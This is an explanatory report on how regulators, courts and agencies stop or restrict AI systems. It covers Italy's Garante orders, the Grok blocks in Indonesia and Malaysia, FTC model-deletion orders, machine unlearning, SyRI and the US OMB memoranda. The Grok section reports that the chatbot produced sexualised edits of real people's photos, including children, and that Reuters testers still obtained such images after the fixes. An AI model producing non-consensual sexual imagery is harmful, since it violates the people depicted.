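The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular worldwide in January 2025. Altroconsumo, an Italian consumer organisation, complained to the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. On 28 January the Garante asked the two companies behind the service what data they collected and why. It gave them 20 days to reply, according to *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* by the law firm Bird & Bird. The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

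In its order of 30 January, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (Garante Privacy, 2025), the Garante confirmed that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores but found that the website still worked in Italy and that registered users could still log in. It concluded that the companies were serving Italians and that the GDPR therefore applied. The alleged breaches included an inadequate privacy policy available only in English, no clear legal basis for processing, storage of data in China without the required safeguards, no representative in the EU, and failure to cooperate with the Garante.

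This time the Garante imposed a "definitive" limit, although it acted urgently and reserved the right to change its decision after an investigation. The order set no conditions for the service's return, probably because the companies had not offered to change anything. It also relied on them to close a website that they said was outside Italian regulators' power. Even if they had cooperated fully, people who had downloaded DeepSeek's weights could have kept running the model themselves.

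### What became of the fines

The Garante later fined both Luka and OpenAI. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for the breaches it had alleged two years earlier, and in a press release titled *AI* it announced a new inquiry into how Luka trained its model. It also found that the age checks Luka had since introduced were still deficient. Luka has challenged the fine in court.

On 2 November 2024 the Garante imposed a larger fine on OpenAI, ordering it to pay €15 million and run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. In March 2025 a Rome court suspended the payment on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full sum, and a year later it annulled the whole decision. The court considered only the first ground, that the Garante had no authority to impose the fine (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

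OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, a few days before the order against ChatGPT. The Irish data protection authority formally recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened its case for a fine. The Garante passed the alleged breaches that were continuing to Ireland and kept those it considered complete before that date. The court held that the Garante should have handed over everything. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body that brings the national authorities together. The opinion says that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists. The court reasoned that, under the Garante's approach, nobody could tell which authority was competent to decide a case without first deciding what kind of breach had occurred.

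The judgment does not clear OpenAI of the alleged breaches, which the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). It does not annul the 2023 block either, but the Garante could not repeat that block against OpenAI in the same way. Now that OpenAI has a recognised EU establishment, an Italian order would need an exception such as Article 66 of the GDPR, which allows urgent national measures for up to three months. A company with no EU establishment can still face a separate order in every member state.

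The block produced results much faster than the fine. OpenAI accepted seven conditions within a month because it wanted its Italian users back, but three years after the first order it had paid no fine. The Garante fined OpenAI partly for allegedly failing to carry out the information campaign required in April 2023. The campaign was due after ChatGPT had returned, when the Garante had already given up most of its leverage.

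### What the ban did to programmers and investors

The order came without warning and applied to one country, which made it useful to economists. Several groups compared the change in activity in Italy with the change over the same days in similar countries, a method called difference-in-differences. If the changes would have been the same without the ban, the difference between them measures its effect.

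Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two working days of Italy's ban on ChatGPT, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation became about 50% less likely to publish a new software release, a fall of 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4% of users a day. They then recovered, and broader measures of their output did not change significantly. Programmers who listed no organisation showed no significant change on any measure.

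The same economists later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which added Spain and covered more than 36,000 users over four working days before the ban and four after it. They found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced users, defined as those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. The only overall loss was in closing issues (reported bugs and tasks), which users did on about a third fewer days than expected, again from a low base.

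ChatGPT may have been slowing beginners down in 2023 by giving them code with errors they could not spot. It may also just have distracted them, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, found that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% in the first week. Such different results for the same few days suggest that the estimated effect of the ban depends heavily on how researchers measure output. The halving of releases is the most striking figure, but it is the least suitable one to quote as the harm the ban did.

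Investors seem to have reacted more strongly. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) ranked listed companies by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or assist with, and matched Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, the more exposed Italian companies lost about 9% of their market value relative to less exposed ones. Small and young companies lost the most, while the Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly.

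Four weeks without a chatbot cannot have destroyed that much value directly. A company worth twelve times its annual profit would lose less than 1% of its value if it earned nothing for a month. The share prices of exposed companies also did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban may have damaged confidence in the long-run prospects of such companies in Italy. If so, the 9% mostly reflects fear of future regulation, which the ban could have caused even if nobody in Italy had been using ChatGPT.

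In a later paper, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) focused on financial analysts, whose link to the tool is more direct. Using software that detects AI-written text, they found that analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate.

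These studies measure what happens when people suddenly lose one tool for a few weeks and expect to get it back. ChatGPT was four months old at the time, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, still worked in Italy. A longer ban could do less economic harm per week, as people found substitutes, or more, as Italian companies fell behind foreign competitors. The results are a poor guide to the economic harm from blocking a chatbot in 2026, because the models are far more capable and businesses have built them into their work.

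### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In January 2026 two governments blocked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, without waiting for xAI to act. Grok was built into the social network X, which xAI also owned. Since late December, users had been asking it to alter photographs of real people, mostly women and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or less. On 9 January X restricted Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers, but people could still use them free in the separate Grok app.

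Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok the next day, describing non-consensual sexual deepfakes as a violation of human rights. Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, followed on 11 January. It had already sent X and xAI two notices that month and considered their replies inadequate because they relied mainly on users to report abuse. In Italy the companies had shut out their own users, but in Indonesia and Malaysia internet providers blocked access on government instructions. The blocks therefore worked mainly against Grok's website and app, and users in both countries found that the Grok account on X still answered them.

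On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs on the network to show real people in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers. X would also stop users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after 12 days, saying that X had put the required safeguards in place. Indonesia restored access conditionally on 1 February, after X sent the ministry a letter listing its measures.

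These changes cannot be attributed to the two blocks alone, because Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January and California's attorney general announced one on the day of X's announcement. The changes were incomplete. Reuters reporters who tested Grok later in January still obtained sexualised versions of ordinary photographs, even when they told it that the people shown had not consented.

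Italy has also used its data protection power against Clothoff, an app that generates fake nude pictures of real people. The Garante imposed a temporary limit on the company that runs it, based in the British Virgin Islands, according to Garante Privacy (2026). A 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act bans "nudification" systems themselves from 2 December 2026.

### How much evasion matters

Critics of national blocks say that anyone can get round them with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Italians tried to do this during the ChatGPT ban. On its first working day, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than Kreitmeir and Raschky would have expected without the ban. Over the week, the use of Tor bridges, which also hide a user's location but are harder to detect, rose by about 9%. *Beyond Code* found that VPN searches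 returned to their earlier level once the ban ended.

Searches for VPNs don't show how many people used one, and many employers forbid VPNs on their networks. The fall in AI use among Italian analysts suggests that the block worked in offices. It probably worked least well against determined people at home, including the teenagers whom the Replika order was meant to protect.

Evasion matters less if a block is meant to make a company change its product. The company then has to lose enough users that it agrees to negotiate, which can happen even if many others evade the block. Whether users can also evade the resulting changes depends on how widely the company applies them.

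| Change | Who it applied to | Can a VPN avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replika: no sexual conversations (Luka's offer) | Users in Italy | Yes |
| ChatGPT: age gate | Users connecting from Italy | Yes |
| ChatGPT: public notice about training data | Everyone | No |
| Grok: no editing of real people into revealing clothing on X | All users | No |
| Grok: no generating such images where they are illegal | Users in those countries | Yes |

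The objection that these orders are easy to evade therefore holds for fixes made only in one country, but mostly not for fixes made everywhere. The DeepSeek case shows a more serious limit on the orders. The company's owners told the Garante that they had no plans to enter the Italian market, so the threat of losing it gave them little reason to negotiate.

Grok also differs from Replika in whom it harms. Replika's risks fell on its users, so keeping Italian children off the service would have protected them. With Grok, the victim is the person in the photograph, and the user who uploads it can be anywhere. Even if nobody in Malaysia could evade a block, someone in another country could still use Grok to undress a Malaysian woman in a photograph, so preventing this requires a change that applies to all users.

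## Orders to delete a model: the US Federal Trade Commission's cases

The Italian orders restricted how chatbot companies could use personal data but left the trained models intact. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, has required several companies to destroy models along with the data behind them. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. Disgorgement normally means giving up the profits of wrongdoing, but a company under one of these orders keeps the money it has already made from its models and loses the models and any future income from them.

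The FTC first used the remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the company had to delete "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part, from" the data. Google and Facebook had kept the algorithms they built, although Google paid $170 million for collecting children's data and Facebook paid $5 billion for deceiving users about privacy. When the FTC ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete algorithms in 2021, Commissioner Rohit Chopra contrasted the order with those two cases and called it an "important course correction", JOLT Digest reported.

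### Three orders

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photos. The FTC alleged that the company had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition without their knowledge or consent. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It had 90 days to delete face embeddings, the strings of numbers that a face recognition system computes from a picture, unless the person had agreed to their creation. It also had 90 days to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from Ever's users, with no exception for consent.

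Everalbum had to send the FTC a statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, for each deletion. The FTC could also demand records, interview willing employees and send staff to pose as customers. These measures cannot prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. The order also lets the company keep anything that other legal duties require it to keep, such as evidence in a lawsuit, until those duties end. A law that made developers preserve a model's weights after a shutdown would therefore take priority over the deletion deadline.

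Everalbum stayed in business after the order. The Ever app had already closed, and the company continued as Paravision, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*.

The next case was against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which marketed a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that they collected personal information from under-13s without properly telling parents or getting their permission, and kept it indefinitely. Hundreds of users who had signed up as over 13 later changed their birth dates to show that they were younger, and kept their access. In March 2022 a court approved a settlement with a $1.5 million penalty. Its clause on models follows Everalbum's almost word for word but refers to children's personal information, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FTC Takes Action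 Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). The FTC's complaint was about how the companies obtained and kept the data, and the agency did not need to show that any algorithm had harmed a child.

In the Rite Aid case, the FTC objected to what the system did. The pharmacy chain used facial recognition to look for people on a watchlist of suspected shoplifters and other criminals. The FTC (2023) alleged in its complaint that some of the system's matches were false, and that employees responded to matches by following customers around the shop or telling them to leave. Rite Aid settled in December 2023, while in bankruptcy, and a judge entered the order two months later. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans the company from using facial recognition in its shops or on its retail websites for five years. It also requires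 deletion of the customer pictures used in the system and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom".

| | Everalbum | WW and Kurbo | Rite Aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged violation | Training face recognition on users' photos without consent | Collecting children's data without parental consent | Using facial recognition in ways that harmed shoppers |
| Models that must go | Those "developed in whole or in part using" users' biometric information | Those "developed in whole or in part using" children's personal information | Those "derived in whole or in part" from the pictures |
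| Deadline for models | 90 days | 90 days | 45 days |
| Proof | Sworn statement | Sworn statement | Sworn statement, plus any replies from third parties |

Rite Aid also had 60 days to find every outside party, except government bodies, that had received the pictures or anything derived from them. It had to tell those parties to delete the material and demand written confirmation. The order does not make Rite Aid responsible if a recipient refuses, and a police force that received pictures may keep them.

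The paper *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how the remedy began with unlawfully collected data and then spread to other kinds of case. Rite Aid is an example of that spread. The five-year ban already stopped the harm in its shops, so deletion mainly served to prevent anyone from reusing the system elsewhere or after the ban.

All three companies settled, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could impose deletion on a company that resisted. According to Mintz, Rebecca Slaughter, then a commissioner, argued that the FTC has this authority because it can order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law". Gesser, Rubin and Gressel point out that the FTC can often obtain terms in a settlement that it might not win in court. The legal basis for the remedy is therefore less secure than one might assume from the number of orders.

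### Which models would have to go?

Suppose a company trains a face recognition model on 10 million photos, 100,000 of which came from app users who never agreed to this use. It fine-tunes the model into two products, one that unlocks doors and one that sorts holiday pictures. It then uses the original model to label a new set of lawfully bought photos, and trains a third product from scratch on the labelled photos.

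The original model must be deleted under the wording of any of the three orders. Only 1% of its training photos were tainted, but the phrase "in part" sets no minimum share.

The company almost certainly has to delete the door and holiday products too. Each began as a copy of the original model's weights, so the earlier training was part of its development even if the company fine-tuned it only on lawful photos.

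The third product is harder to classify, because its weights are new and it has never processed an app user's photo. Under the Everalbum wording, the company could plausibly argue that it developed this product using the original model's labels, and that those labels are not its users' biometric information. The FTC could answer that the company had used the information indirectly. The Rite Aid wording is worse for the company, because it covers data as well as models and uses the broader word "derived". The labels are data derived from a model that was derived from the photos, so it seems the third product would have to be deleted too. If the company had instead labelled the app users' photos and trained on those, the product would fall under both wordings.

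No court has ruled on this difference, but it matters more now that companies often train one model on another's outputs. Read literally, "derived in whole or in part" sets no limit, so it could cover a fifth or sixth generation of models with hardly any trace of the original photos. A clearer order would state whether it covers models trained on another model's outputs and, if so, for how many generations.

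### Why a company cannot simply take the data out

Deleting a photo from the training set does not change a model already trained on it. During training, a program shows the model examples in small batches and slightly adjusts the model's weights after each batch to reduce its errors. Each adjustment builds on the earlier ones, so the influence of one photo spreads across many weights and mixes with that of later examples. Engineers therefore cannot locate that influence in the model file and cut it out.

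The reliable solution is to train a new model without the tainted data, which can cost about as much as training the first one. The company has to know which data was tainted, and it needs good records to convince anyone else that the data was left out. An inspector can compare the new training set with the list of forbidden photos and could repeat part of the training to check the records. The finished weights are much weaker evidence, because different datasets can lead to the same weights, as Thudi and colleagues showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022). Nobody can therefore prove from the weights alone that a particular photo played no part.

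Machine unlearning methods are meant to remove the influence of some data without retraining the whole model. Bourtoule and colleagues, in *Machine Unlearning* (2021), proposed dividing the training data among several smaller models and combining their answers. To remove a photo, the company retrains only the small model that used it. This guarantees that the photo no longer influences the system, but the company has to build the system that way from the start.

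Most methods for making an existing large model unlearn data adjust its weights until it behaves as if it had never seen the data. Researchers test the result by, for example, trying to make the model reproduce a text it should have forgotten. If it does, the unlearning has failed, but a model that passes one test may still fail a better one. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) showed that storing the weights less precisely, a common way to save memory, could bring forgotten material back. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's general usefulness, models retained on average 21% of the target knowledge before this compression and 83% after it.

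Even perfect unlearning would probably not satisfy the FTC's orders. If a company made its face recognition model unlearn every app user, it would still have developed the model partly with their photos, and the model may still be better at recognising other people because of those photos. Unlearning can protect the people in the data, but it lets the company keep some of what it gained by breaking the law. Retraining without their photos removes both the data's influence and that gain.

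### The European test

Under European law, what remains in the model matters more. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board answered questions from the Irish authority about models trained on personal data. An authority that finds the training unlawful can impose fines and limit processing, as Italy's did. It can also order the company to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset or, where that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model itself. Any such order must be proportionate.

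Under the Opinion, a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, and so is the chance that ordinary queries will reveal it. The company has to document this and cannot just assert that the model contains only numbers. If a company trains a model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running the model, and the earlier breach should not affect its later use. The authority can still punish the original training.

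The company with the ten million photos might therefore keep its model in Europe if it could prove that nobody could recover personal data from it. An order worded like the FTC's would allow no such defence. If the company sold the model while it still contained personal data, the buyer would also have to appropriately check whether the seller had developed it lawfully.

This approach is fairer to a company that made a mistake and fixed it, but it depends on tests for extraction, which have the same weakness as tests for unlearning.

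### Destruction as a copyright remedy

Copyright owners have an older legal route to getting a model deleted. Section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act lets a court, in its final judgment, order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles that could be used to reproduce them, such as printing plates. In its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in December 2023, The New York Times asked for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporate its work. To win such an order, an owner has to persuade the court that the model is itself an infringing copy or an article that could be used to reproduce one, and the court may still choose another remedy.

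In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit brought by authors, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on their books was fair use but that Anthropic had no right to keep a permanent library of pirated copies. That September Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement that required it to destroy the pirated files but not any model. This follows from the ruling, which faulted Anthropic for the library and not for the training. An order with the FTC's wording would have covered every model that Anthropic had developed even partly with those files.

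Two European courts soon disagreed about whether a model contains copies at all. On 4 November 2025 the High Court in London rejected the picture agency Getty Images' claim that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy", because the model's weights did not store Getty's photographs. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of German song lyrics, because they had memorised the words and could reproduce them. It ordered OpenAI to stop the infringement but did not order it to destroy the models. The decisions concern different models and laws, but a rights holder seeking destruction is in a much stronger position if it can get the model to reproduce its work.

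### The FTC after 2025

The FTC has grown more reluctant to order deletion. On 23 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The order directed agencies to review earlier actions that conflicted with the new policy, according to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026). DiResta was one of Rite Aid's lawyers in the facial recognition case.

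The FTC later set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. The order had barred Rytr from offering a service for generating customer reviews but had not required it to delete a model. The reversal still matters for products with both lawful and unlawful uses. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* concludes that the agency will now want evidence of consumer harm before it calls a practice unfair.

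Several recent privacy settlements omit the clause on models. The FTC's *Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) against the toy company Apitor concerns children's data, as the Kurbo case did, and gives Apitor 60 days to delete personal information, but it does not mention models or algorithms. This may be only because the FTC accused Apitor of collecting and disclosing children's locations, not of training anything on them. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy required no deletion. Kochava, a company accused of selling people's location data, had to remove identifying or sensitive details from its old data, and its order lasts ten years where comparable ones lasted twenty, according to Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026). Three former officials, two of them from the FTC, object in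 Notice & Comment's *FTC's Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement* that Kochava may still use sensitive location data itself, for example to sort people into groups for advertisers.

The FTC still orders companies to delete data. In June 2026, it gave final approval to an order against the school software company Illuminate Education, Alston & Bird reported. The order requires the company to delete data it does not need, according to Melton's *FTC Order Underscores Growing Focus on Children's Privacy*.

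The dating site OkCupid is the best test of the change, because its data did train models. In 2014 OkCupid gave about 3 million users' photos, with demographic data, to Clarifai, a facial recognition company in which some OkCupid executives had invested. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its sister company Match Group Americas on 30 March 2026. The companies promised not to misrepresent their privacy practices, but they did not have to pay or delete anything. On the same day, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deleting data and algorithms was "viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). He added that all options remained available but that a remedy had to solve the problem.

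Clarifai deleted the photos anyway and certified this to the FTC on 7 April. Nine days later it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had criticised the settlement, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). An FTC spokesperson called the criticism of the settlement "completely baseless".

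### Deterrence and its price

According to Akin Gump's *FTC Orders Company to Delete Algorithms*, Slaughter and her co-authors argued for deletion in 2021 because a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm built with it. Gesser and colleagues add that complex models can take years and millions of dollars to build and are hard to replace, so the threat of losing one is a powerful deterrent. That deterrent matters more because the FTC often cannot fine a company for a first offence. It had no power to penalise OkCupid for the violations it alleged, so without a deletion order the company had to do little more than promise to comply with the law.

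Deletion is a weaker remedy if it comes late. Twelve years passed between OkCupid's transfer of the photos and Clarifai's deletion of the models, and the FTC had been investigating since 2019. A leading model can become obsolete in a year or two, so a company may lose only a product it would soon have retired. Everalbum had closed its app before its order became final. These cases show little about how a company would respond to the threat of losing its most valuable current model.

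The main objection is that deletion can be far out of proportion to the violation. If a small share of a popular chatbot's training data was unlawful, an order worded like Everalbum's would still require the company to delete the whole model. Hospitals, schools and software companies that had done nothing wrong would lose a tool they relied on. The harm would increase with the model's usefulness, however minor the breach.

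This objection is convincing for a general-purpose model trained on a small amount of tainted data, but much less so for a face recognition model built mostly from photos taken without consent. It also overstates the harm to users if the company can offer another model. OpenAI gave about as much notice before retiring the last versions of GPT-4o as Everalbum had to delete its models, so users already face retirements on a similar timescale. Deletion is more difficult when all of a company's current models derive from the same tainted data, because it has no clean replacement. An authority could then order the company to stop using the data at once but give it enough time to train a new model before destroying the old one.

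## Public bodies ending their own automated systems

When a government runs an automated system, the agency in charge can usually stop it without having to fight a company. But stopping it may mean admitting a mistake, giving up savings or finding staff to take over the work. In the Netherlands, campaigners had to go to court to end a system for detecting welfare fraud. Under a standing rule, US government agencies must stop using certain AI if it lacks safeguards. Other systems ended because the officials in charge gave up on them.

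### A court removes the legal basis for SyRI

The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Municipalities, benefit agencies and the tax authority could ask the social affairs ministry to link their files and compare the records with a list of risk indicators. One indicator was a sign that two people registered at different addresses lived together. Each indicator a person matched added points to their score, and rarer ones added more. Analysts at the labour inspectorate then reviewed people who scored above a cut-off. If they still found someone suspicious, the ministry issued a risk report, which marked the person as worth investigating. The ministry had no duty to tell the person.

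A coalition of civil society groups sued the state in 2018, and a trade union federation joined them. On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court held that the SyRI legislation did not strike the fair balance that Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires between the purpose of fighting fraud and the invasion of people's private lives (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The court accepted that the state had a good reason to fight fraud and that risk profiles were not unlawful in themselves.

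The main problem was secrecy, because the legislation did not reveal which indicators SyRI used, how the risk model worked or how the inspectorate had validated it. The state explained the scoring in outline during the case, but the judges could not check the explanation. People with a risk report had no real way to contest it, and others could not find out whether the government had used their data properly.

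Officials had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and the court saw a risk that it would make biased connections based on low income or an immigrant background. The judges found that nobody could tell whether the safeguards against discrimination were good enough unless they could see the model, but did not find that SyRI had discriminated. The inspectorate's analysts checked for false matches, but how they made the final selection was also secret.

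The court also objected to the amount of data. The legislation listed the permitted categories, but the list was so long that it covered almost every kind of personal data. Each agency judged for itself whether its files were needed for a project, and no independent body reviewed the combined data beforehand.

The court declared that the two parts of the legislation dealing with SyRI had "no binding effect" for four of the claimant organisations and the people whose interests they promote. The government therefore had no legal basis for running SyRI on those people, which in practice made it difficult to run the system at all. Privacy First, one of the claimants, says the ruling required the government to stop this profiling immediately, but the judgment contains no such order. The government did not appeal. Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019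 under pressure from the lawsuit.

The court left in place another section of the act that lets agencies pool data to fight fraud. It also refused to order the state to disclose the risk models or destroy all the personal data it had collected for SyRI, a claim it considered too general. The legislation had required officials to remove data from SyRI within two years, but that deadline was in the provisions the court had declared non-binding. General data protection law still applied to the data, but the court did not decide what should happen to it.

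### The American rule: safeguards or stop

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets management rules for federal agencies on the president's behalf. In *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memorandum numbered M-24-10, OMB gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum safeguards to AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it until they had. The safeguards included an impact assessment, testing in realistic conditions and an evaluation by someone who had not helped develop the system. If the risks remained unacceptable even with the safeguards in place, the agency had to stop using the system. A footnote left each agency to work out how to decommission AI already in use without seriously disrupting essential services.

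The first deadline ended very few uses of AI. Agencies could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year, and by mid-December they had received extensions for 206 of the 227 uses they had classed as affecting rights or safety, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024). Independent evaluation was among the safeguards they most often asked for more time to complete. OMB considered whether refusing an extension would force the AI offline and interrupt critical government services, so an agency that depended heavily on an unchecked system had a better case for keeping it running.

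In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It kept the duty to stop using noncompliant systems but gave agencies another year to comply, so a system that missed the first deadline could stay in use for 16 months after that deadline.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
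|---|---|---|
| AI covered | "Rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" | "High-impact" |
| Deadline to comply or stop | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Extensions | Up to one year, from OMB | No provision for them |
| Waivers | From the agency's own chief AI officer | From the agency's own chief AI officer |
| Trials | Exempt only in controlled conditions | Small, short pilots exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them |
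| Telling people about adverse decisions made with AI | Required for rights-impacting AI | Not among the minimum safeguards |

To waive a safeguard, the chief AI officer must find in writing that applying it would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The same official is responsible for promoting AI within the agency, which is a conflict of interest. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

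AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, health or access to public services. OMB presumes that certain uses, including benefit fraud detection, meet this test, but an agency can document why a particular system does not. If software flags a claim as suspicious and a caseworker then investigates and stops the payment, the agency could argue that the caseworker's findings, not the flag, were the principal basis for stopping it. The Dutch court, by contrast, treated a risk report as having a significant effect on a person's private life in itself.

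Agencies listed 110 systems as presumed high-impact but found not to be, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop it would be much easier to ask whether AI was part of the decision-making process at all. That test would cover many more systems, some of them trivial, but would be harder to evade.

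### How many uses stopped in 2026

There is no public count of the systems that agencies ended because of the rule. After the 3 April 2026 deadline, the news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The replies and updated inventories described in its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* include only five identifiable high-impact uses that agencies retired or moved back to an earlier stage. Four were at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which kept 90 others in operation. The fifth was a State Department pilot listed as retired in the inventory, although a spokesperson said the department had decommissioned nothing.

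Even five may be an overcount, because some of the Veterans Affairs systems went back to "pre-deployment" and could return. The total could also be higher. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short, and NASA said it had removed such uses, but FedScoop reported no numbers for either agency.

Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact, which freed them from the safeguards. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did it with a records management system. The change may well be right for office software, but the EPA also had a high-impact system in operation that still did not meet all the requirements. FedScoop found hardly any waivers. Its one example was for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which the Department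 of Energy did not class as high-impact anyway.

The departments of Justice and Homeland Security, which have more high-impact uses than any agency except Veterans Affairs, had not published an update. Before the deadline, none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*.

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which reorganises OMB's published government-wide data, counts 314 retired uses out of 3,611. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), "retired" includes projects that an agency abandoned during development. The form has no field for the reason, so a system that failed a safety test looks the same as one replaced with a cheaper product. Agencies have to list a retired use for only one year. The inventory also leaves out the Department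 of Defense, so it would not show the removal of Anthropic's Claude from US defence use.

AI Analytics found that agencies had left the answers about safeguards blank for about 71% of the 445 high-impact uses. This figure overstates how secretive agencies were, because OMB requires those answers only for fully deployed systems. According to Government Executive (2026), Veterans Affairs had 215 of the 445 uses, and fewer than half of those were in operation by April. The answers agencies did give are more worrying, because testing was still in progress for 82 of the 127 uses with an answer about testing before deployment. Some of those answers may date from before the deadline.

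The rule may have worked even if agencies stopped few systems, since the threat of a stop could have pushed them to adopt safeguards. Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact systems. But agencies are describing their own work in these fields, and outsiders have little power to challenge what they write. M-25-21 expressly creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed by a non-compliant system cannot rely on the memorandum to have it switched off, whereas the Dutch claimants could rely on a human rights treaty.

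### Systems that officials gave up on

Agencies also end systems without a court ruling or a deadline. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) studied such decisions for the Data Justice Lab, a research group at Cardiff University. They searched for automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled, then examined some in detail in fraud detection, policing and child welfare (Civic Tech Field Guide, *Automating Public Services*). The final list had 61 cancelled projects in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Europe (Carnegie UK, *New government technologies need more scrutiny*, 2022).

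The reasons for cancelling often overlapped, and included officials' doubts about whether a system worked, lawsuits, and criticism from campaigners and journalists. The researchers wrote in The MJ, a local government magazine, that some agencies had found their systems less useful than expected. In 2017, for instance, the head of the child welfare agency in Illinois dropped software that scored children's risk of serious harm, telling the Chicago Tribune that it had not predicted the bad cases. SyRI is an example of overlapping reasons, as Rotterdam made its own decision to stop using it while campaigners were suing the state.

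The survey cannot show how often governments cancel automated systems, because it has no comparable count of the systems they kept. It probably also over-represents controversial cases, because these produce news reports and court papers, while cases where an agency quietly lets a contract expire are much harder to find.

An agency may also stop its systems because policy has changed. The US Small Business Administration had an internal list of 21 AI uses in 2024. Its officials told the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, that as of March 2025 they had decommissioned, paused or never deployed each one. FedScoop reported that the pause was meant to give staff time to check the systems against new executive orders. One discontinued system had looked for fraud in pandemic loans.

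### What Robodebt left to undo

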